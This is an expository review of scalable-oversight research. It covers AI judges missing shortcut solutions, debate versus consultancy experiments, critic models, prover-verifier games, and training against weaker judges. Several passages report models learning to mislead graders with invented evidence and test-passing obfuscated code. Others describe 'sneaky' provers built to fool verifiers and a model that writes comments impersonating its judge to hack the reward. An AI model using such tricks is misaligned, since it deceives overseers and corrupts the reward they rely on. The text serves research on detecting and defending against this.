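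### AI judges and shortcut solutions

An AI judge knows more science than most people, but it too can mistake an argument that looks sound for one that is. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as recalling a formula that the problem asks the solver to derive. PhD-level experts labeled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and found shortcuts in about 35% of them.

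The same three models then judged the solutions by majority vote. When one of them had written the solution, it did not vote, and the other two had to agree. The judges saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. They caught 63 of 103 shortcuts, or 61%, and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They caught 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. The real figures may be lower, because the researchers deliberately oversampled solutions that an earlier AI judge had found suspicious.

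A shortcut can still be a good justification. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, then multiplied numbers in that range until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. For an overseer who only wants the answer, the multiplication is enough to confirm it, as it was for 83 and 97.

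Other shortcuts do leave the conclusion unsupported. In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this salt is 81% thallium, and stopped. It hadn't ruled out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), because it never calculated their percentages. To notice the gap, a judge has to think of the other salts and do the calculations the model skipped.

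Ren and colleagues think that AI judges miss shortcuts mainly on problems they couldn't have worked through themselves. They base this on reading the judges' mistakes, not on an experiment that varied ability, and some of their other results don't fit this explanation well. Replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Qwen3.7-Max lowered the panel's agreement with the experts, although Qwen had solved more of the study's problems than Claude. Agreement fell further with Qwen than with DeepSeek-V3.2 in Claude's place, although DeepSeek had solved only a third as many problems as Qwen. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't make a model good at judging solutions to it.

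Some of the missed errors could have been caught without advanced knowledge. One solution claimed that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, but the number equals 23 × 23 × 1,867. The expert found the error by dividing, which the AI judge could also have done instead of accepting the claim.

Agreement between AI judges did little to reveal such errors. Gemini and Claude agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on one set of 300 solutions, while the researchers' original Gemini judge had reached only 0.42 with the experts. The expert labels also contain errors, since one person labeled each solution and about 3% of the problems were faulty, but that much noise is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

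Shortcuts were also most common on the problems that are hardest to judge. The panel flagged 2% of solutions to easy problems, 28% of solutions to competition problems and 37% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, Haiku could tell right answers from wrong ones on the easier science questions but not on that exam.

### Judging one step at a time

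A judge who can't evaluate a whole argument could evaluate one step and leave the rest to other judges. Saunders and colleagues tried this with people in 2020, in the factored evaluation experiments mentioned earlier, and Zhang and colleagues report that the combined verdict was unreliable.

Later attempts with models have not clearly solved the problem. Recchia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break long answers into single factual claims. A program compared these claims with web search results, and Claude then combined the findings into a verdict. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the original question directly.

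Ren and colleagues tried a judge that looked for a mistake in each step of a solution. It found no mistake in 15% of the shortcut solutions but found one in 53% of the clean solutions, often a small slip that didn't affect the result. Such a judge looks for the wrong kind of flaw, because every step in the thallium solution is true and the problem is a missing step. A judge who sees only the line "thallium sulfate is 81% thallium" can confirm it without learning that nobody considered the nitrate.

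Splitting works better when someone has first confirmed that the steps, if true, are enough to establish the conclusion. The conference organizer did this by listing every requirement before checking any. In an ordinary justification, deciding whether the steps are enough may be the hardest part, and a judge who sees only one step can't do it.

### Whether explanations help only by making answers easier to verify

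Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) give a general explanation for why AI explanations so often disappoint. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself, so explanations will rarely let a person and an AI together do better than either could alone.

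Bowman and colleagues found such a joint advantage, but the studies by Si, Recchia and Steyvers did not. Si's workers scored 74% with explanations, against 78% for ChatGPT. Recchia's participants scored 71% and then 73% to 74%, against 75% for the model both times. Steyvers's participants, answering exam questions with a model's help, scored 51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with Google's PaLM 2, one or two points below the models. These results fit the account but are not a severe test of it, because nobody separately measured how easy the answers were to verify. Without that measure, a supporter can claim that any explanation that failed to help must have been hard to verify.

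How people caught errors is better evidence. They mostly relied on contradictions, which a reader can verify from the text alone. In Si's study, they also did better at catching ChatGPT's errors when they had source passages than when they had a summary of those passages.

Other results show that giving people the means to check an answer is not enough. Si's fourth group had both the explanation and the passages, and Recchia's freelancers had the web, 20 minutes and a list of things to look up, but neither group became reliably better at rejecting wrong answers. An overseer also has to use the evidence she has, and weigh it fairly once she has seen an answer.

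Steyvers's results are harder to reconcile with the word "only". A phrase such as "I am not sure", when it matched the model's real confidence, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without making any answer easier to check. Fok and Weld might reply that the phrase describes the source rather than explaining the answer. In that case their account could still be right, but an overseer has another way to improve her judgments, the one Goldman recommends.

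Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of grading a person's reliance on an AI. Accepting a false answer is always a mistake when graded by outcome, but when graded by strategy it is correct if the AI was more likely than the person to be right at the time. Someone who is right 55% of the time alone will get more answers right by deferring to a model that is right 75% of the time, so it was reasonable for the participants in these studies to defer as often as they did. But a user who always defers will accept all the model's errors, and if her verdicts serve as the training reward, they give the model no information about which answers were wrong.

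### Failures of knowledge and failures of attention

A judge may accept a bad justification because she lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with it, or because she didn't read it carefully. Suppose a function wrongly gives 29 days for February 2100. A reviewer who believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year will approve it however carefully she reads. A reviewer who knows the rule about centuries may approve it too, if she skims the output. Telling them to slow down would help only the second reviewer.

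The studies contain clear examples of both. A reader who missed ChatGPT's contradiction about Hughes wasn't paying attention, and the AI judge that skipped the division by 23 made the same kind of mistake. So did Claude Opus 4 when it praised the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, since the text contained everything needed to reject that critique. Most people who accepted a wrong answer about the law of evidence lacked knowledge. Many of Si's workers said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

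Inattention is common outside experiments. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summary of a search clicked through to check it against a source. One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept a system's advice, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did.

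Recchia's participants had to state their own answer and a probability before they saw the model's, and they still deferred to it. The freelancers had plenty of time, and the later ones also earned a bonus of $15 for each right answer, about equal to their basic fee. Without GPT-4's list, the later group was no more accurate than the earlier one, at 74%. With the list, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 72% for the earlier group. If carelessness had been the main problem, these measures should have made a larger difference. The freelancers seem to have lacked the legal or medical knowledge to recognize which of the pages they found mattered.

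Confirmation bias falls between the two kinds of failure. A biased reader spends the time and may find the right page, but pays more attention to evidence that supports the answer she has seen. Hiding the model's answer until she has finished her own research could prevent this, but it would take her much longer, and she would have to be able to do the research unaided.

An overseer who lacks knowledge needs a fact, a standard or a person she didn't have before. An almanac is enough to answer the question about the year 2100. For the question about the thallium salt, she needs someone to mention the nitrate, and then she can do the arithmetic herself. For a question about the law of evidence, even a correct objection may rest on a rule she has never heard of, and then she also has to decide whether to believe the objection.

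## Does a rival argument improve a weaker judge's verdicts?

A second model could mention the nitrate to a judge who hadn't thought of it. Researchers have tested whether judges do better when a rival argues back, with conflicting results. In early experiments from 2018, Irving and colleagues found that debaters could help a limited judge classify images more accurately by revealing information.

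Several later experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. Carro and colleagues review them, as does *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't make people's answers more accurate. But in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters, but not the judges, read the text, and found that the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges in this set-up, and helped more when they had optimized the debaters for persuasiveness. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in these debates were correct up to 88% of the time.

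Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the work in 2024 to mathematics, coding and logic, where a judge can see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and debate didn't reliably beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested model-written critiques without a full debate. The critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and in code, though the critics also reported flaws that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize. An overseer may therefore need a better critic for each new model to keep noticing flaws as well as before.

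### Missing information and missing ability

The judges in Michael's and Khan's experiments didn't have the text being debated, but they could understand it, so once a debater quoted the decisive sentence, they could read for themselves what it said. A judge who can't understand the material may be unable to decide even when she has all of it. If she doesn't know what a free functor is, an accurate quotation about free functors won't help her, and the critic's best objection may be as hard for her to assess as the original answer.

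Debate's gains when the judge lacks information may not carry over to cases where the judge lacks ability, because some of those gains come from debaters showing the judge evidence. A judge who could read the whole text would get that evidence without a debate. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and call a difference in information a poor proxy for a difference in ability.

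Still, many overseers do lack information. A reviewer with ten minutes for a large change to a program hasn't read most of it, so she is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. The QuALITY results are good evidence about whether a rival argument would help her, but much weaker evidence about whether it would help a reviewer who couldn't understand the change even with time to read all of it.

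### People who start from a wrong belief

In an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested people on subjects they knew little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims on ten scientific and technical topics, each with one true and one false claim. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

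Each judge first answered a general question, in this case whether anyone had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. A judge who thinks nobody has will tend to pick the false claim about American policy. The researchers made sure that about half the judges held the wrong general belief, removing some responses at random where the groups were uneven. The judge then chose between the two specific claims, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy group, a single copy instead argued for an assigned claim, either the true one or the false one.

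In three other variations, one group read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic, while two groups read a debate, chose again, and then discussed the question, one with other people and the other with two models. The paper reports 507 human decisions, but the groups in its main results add up to 493. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, and for the two discussion groups they cover the choices made before the discussion.

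| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then a related claim | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) | 18 | 11 |
| Debate, later discussion with people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussion with models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 18 | 14 |

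Accuracy in the main debate group rose 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while the consultancy group didn't improve. But the debate group had started unusually low, so its gain probably overstates the effect. The two discussion groups had followed the same procedure as the debate group up to this stage, and accuracy across all three rose ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%.

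Debate did better than consultancy only among people who began with the right claim. Of these, 16% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 44% after talking to a consultant. Among people who began with the wrong claim, 35% of those in the three debate groups switched to the right one, compared with 41% in consultancy.

Even with this benefit, the judges were far from reliable. Guessing would give 50%, and they were right 57.6% of the time. With 92 people, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. An overseer could ignore verdicts from unsure judges. When the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy was 75%, but they had to discard 72% of the verdicts.

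The task was also easier in one respect than the oversight problem it represents. Carro and colleagues say that it was difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, and that it required little multi-step reasoning. A debater who mentions that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 has given the judge most of what he lacked. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judges who lack information than about judges who lack ability. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts check them.

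### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues then examined how the judges would have done by voting. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups after the debate, up from 43.1% before. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest in the human experiments. The weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, so it may not be better. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, and nobody has yet tested voting in an experiment designed for it.

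People were no more accurate after discussing the debate with each other for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% of the time after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An overseer who saw only the confidence ratings might think the discussion had made them more accurate.

### Weaker models as judges

Weaker models had mixed results when they judged the same debates. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before reading a debate and 78.9% afterwards. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain among five commercial models. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

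The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little. A person who asked one of them and accepted its answer would have done much better than the people who read debates. This works only if the model has no reason to mislead her, which an overseer usually can't assume.

To make the models start out wrong more often, the researchers instructed them to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% after debates and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some of the differences may reflect how each model reconciled the two instructions rather than how well it judged arguments.

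Panels of models did better when their members differed. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, possibly by chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Members who disagreed with the majority often gave in, even when they were right. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

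### How hard consultancy is to beat

Rahman and colleagues also found that human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were skeptical. GPT-4o argued every side, with access to reference sources. Over 448 sessions of each kind, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

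These averages depend on how often the consultant argued for the truth, which the researchers set at about half the time. Their detailed results imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer and 37% of the time when it defended the false one. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would have beaten debate.

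A consultant that is wrong half the time is a reasonable baseline for an overseer who fears that her model may be deceiving her, but it is easy to beat if her model usually gives its honest best answer. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy group, too, a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 50%.

Debate also made Rahman's judges less overconfident, but not enough to make their confidence very useful. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Assigning 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25.

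### Critics that choose their own side

Elasky and colleagues did not assign the models sides to argue. A proposer model solved a problem and argued for its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic read the solution and decided whether to agree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule and complete a grid.

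The researchers graded judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. A judge who accepts every solution scores poorly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how much the score changed when a critic joined and how often judges had done their own check when they reached a correct verdict.

| Problems | Proposer and critic / judge | Change in macro-F1 | Own check, without critic | Own check, with critic |
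|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions but rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic often gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail. The first gain of 14.0 points shrank to 7.3 when the researchers used a simpler prompt for the judge, but it remained significant.

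Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions failed in the last two pairs, so the data can't show which matters more. The pattern also comes from only five pairs.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairs and didn't make them more accurate. This is some evidence that an overseer can save time by asking for one independent critique, at least when the critic is honest. Rebuttals might matter more when the critic invents faults.

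In the successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, so an overseer would have done about as well by adopting the critic's opinion. Having the judge check the critic would be more valuable if the critic were dishonest, but the experiment didn't include a dishonest critic.

### Letting the models settle the dispute

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a cooperative method they call disagreement resolution. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the particular premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then judged.

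| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have given 50%, so the debates did not help these judges decide which model to believe. They did better when each model made its case without seeing the other's. Disagreement resolution did best overall, but its advantage came from one pair of models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it averaged 56.5%, below the 59.3% for independent arguments.

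It is doubtful whether the judge was overseeing anything. The models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Her accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the models persuaded each other of the correct answer. When they agreed on a wrong answer, she had almost no chance of noticing. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and say that the method is as vulnerable as debate if the models don't.

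An overseer who knew from the models' records which one in each pair was more accurate would also have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and accepting that model's answers. The more accurate model was right on 64.6% of these questions on average.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G in a particular contest and her opponent has rating H, her chance of winning is

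P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with an equal rating wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers fitted separate ratings for judging and debating, and compared them with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. Stronger models were better judges on most of the question sets. However, stronger debaters were hardly any better at getting judges to choose wrongly, perhaps because their opponents' extra skill cancelled out their own.

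The researchers then calculated what would happen if each trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which would oversee the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for their other three contests, which included finding hidden flaws in code. This comparison makes debate look far better than it is, because a judge who picks a debater at random succeeds half the time, whereas guessing almost never works in the other contests. The estimate for debate, which was projected from fitted lines rather than observed, is less than two points above chance and gets closer to 50% as the gap grows.

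### Why the studies disagree

Differences in what the judges lacked explain much of the conflict. The people judging in Carro's and Rahman's experiments lacked facts that debaters could supply in a sentence. Jiang's judges lacked the ability to follow graduate-level reasoning, and two opposing arguments left them guessing. Elasky's judges had trouble solving the problems but could often test a specific objection to a solution, which takes less ability. A rival seems to help when it can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check.

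How the sides are chosen matters too. If researchers assign them, one debater always has to defend a false answer, and the judge knows that exactly one side is right. Elasky's critic could agree with the proposer, so its disagreement was itself evidence that something was wrong. Jiang's debaters started with their own answers but had to keep defending them, even if the other model's argument would otherwise have led them to switch.

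The size of the ability gap alone doesn't explain the results. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best at a moderate gap, since Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters and the small open models too far below them. But the people in their experiment were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than Claude Sonnet 4 was, and debate helped them. In Elasky's programming tests, two pairs had almost the same gap in the share of problems they could solve (8.5 and 8.7 percentage points), yet a critic helped in only one of them.

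### Prior beliefs and the grounds of a verdict

Carro and colleagues' experiment also bears on whether judges can get beyond relative grounds. In the main debate group, judges with the right general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%, and those with the wrong one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. Rahman's experiment is less informative because the skeptics began almost as accurate as the others (62.0% against 64.2%). Their general views about the pandemic evidently did little to help them judge whether a particular claim was true.

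Of the 45 judges with a wrong general belief in the debates, 13 switched to the true claim and two to the false one. With a consultant, six of 32 such judges switched to the true claim and seven to the false one. If people accepted only what fitted their general belief, debate should not have improved these judges' verdicts. The numbers are small, and the improvement wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but the results suggest that hearing both sides gave the truth of a claim more influence on the verdicts.

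A defender of the relative view can explain this by pointing out that someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew may still have heard of Concorde. A debater can then use one of his beliefs to correct another, as happened with the reviewer and the newspaper archive. The results from model judges support this view more strongly. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the wrong general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates, but when it was told to hold the right one, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%.

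Starting beliefs still mattered a great deal for the human judges too. In every human group, judges with a wrong general belief ended with accuracy below 50%, worse than chance. Voting didn't remove the problem. When votes were weighted by confidence, groups in which most members held the right general belief chose correctly 86.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most held the wrong one. An organizer can't directly select the first kind of group without already knowing which belief is true, and a good record on questions with known answers, whether a person's or a model's, may not carry over to a question that is still open.

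## What happens when models are trained to convince a weaker judge

In most of those experiments, nobody had trained the models on their judge's verdicts. Once a developer trains a model this way, it adapts to the judge, and her approval can become weaker evidence that the model is right.

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A model's justifications convince her of 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, once a justification has convinced her, the probability that the claim is true is

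P(true | convinced) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

Now suppose that training teaches the model to convince her of 88% of false claims. By the same calculation, the probability that a claim is true when it convinces her is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.88), or about 51%. She feels as convinced as before, but her conviction is now almost no evidence that a claim is true. A developer who tracks only her approval will think the model has improved, because it now convinces her 89% of the time instead of 75%.

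A model can win more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Training favors whichever is easier to learn, so the result depends largely on whether the model can find the right answer and how hard the judge is to fool.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that this can happen with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a reward model, which imitates human ratings and can grade far more outputs than people can. The researchers trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

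The researchers tried two reward models for the stories. One was trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other to predict votes on Chatbot Arena. A program received a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 freelancers judged the story answers, with three minutes per answer and the story in front of them. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The graders didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

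| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Graders' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the graders ended up wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent 558 seconds on the programs, up from 540.

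In the studies by Si and Recchia, people caught many errors because a model contradicted itself. Wen's story model also contradicted itself before RLHF, for example by starting to defend answer A and ending up defending B. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The programming model learned to write programs that were hard to read but passed every test the graders thought of. In one case, the program it wrote after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the one it wrote before, but still passed all of the grader's tests.

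When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Whether the model could have learned to be right

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the story model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training program cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge arguments only by how they sounded.

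The three researchers reran the Chatbot Arena version but gave both models the full stories. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking, in which the reward rises while real performance falls. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. The original result therefore seems to have depended on both the missing text and the choice of model.

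Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, since the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often work with it too.

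The graders' errors were real, whatever caused them, but the story experiment is a poor model of scalable oversight, where the trained model has more knowledge than its judge. Wen's story model usually had less information than the graders, who could look up the passage, and it had little to learn except persuasion. Giving the right answer might be easier for a more capable model. The experiment shows what can happen when a model can't find the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

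Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has led models in commercial use to do so. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses their top rating. On one benchmark, its answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

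### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also try to make right answers more convincing than wrong ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round had two steps.

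1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. They then trained the prover in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned the most for right answers that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned the most for wrong answers that convinced the verifier.

The sneaky prover is meant to find the verifier's weak spots so that the next round of training can remove them. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this game reaches a stable outcome only if the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts every one of them and rejects every wrong solution. The guarantees for interactive proofs hold against any prover, but a real verifier has been trained only against the tricks that earlier provers found.

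The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to judge them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, even though training never used human judgments as a reward. The method produces a model that is good at fooling people as well as one that is easy to check. The researchers could tell the two apart because they had assigned the roles and knew the answers.

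The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to be right, though people found that model's solutions hard to evaluate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Nguyen describes a similar loss when experts limit themselves to decisions they can justify to the public.

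Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. Then they trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a weaker verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. They rewarded the translator for being convincing when the solver was right and penalized it for being convincing when the solver was wrong. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for the prover in their version of the ordinary game. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of its low score.

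They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so nobody knows whether these are easier for a person to check.

### Training with a critic and no known answers

Both methods need known answers for training, and an overseer often has none. Debate training uses a critic instead. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate QuALITY questions from assigned sides, and their judge became more accurate. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also improves a model's own answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

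The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which objected to the solution before the judge voted. If six of eight votes favored the solution, the model earned 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. A third version rewarded the model for matching the true answer, to estimate the best achievable result. The baseline and debate versions used the true answers only to measure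 progress.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. To measure the judge's own performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones, the coefficient is

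MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If half the claims are true, a judge who is convinced by 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones scores 0.35. If the judge is instead convinced by 88% of false claims, the score drops to 0.03. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's score fell steadily, but with a critic it took much longer to fall.

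The baseline model, trained without a critic, learned some crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written in the voice of the judge or a critic. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic was present, the model didn't learn to impersonate the judge, but it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally claimed that the problem was flawed.

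Another experiment may explain why such tricks spread so quickly. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, what the baseline model learned about pleasing the judge still worked fairly well on new problems, while skills learned from true answers carried over less well. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problems, so one trick can work on all of them, while mathematical skills are more specific.

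The two-point difference in peak accuracy is modest. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but they warn that this is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debating model with a learning rate four times lower, which may explain some of the delay in hacking. The steadiness after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline model.

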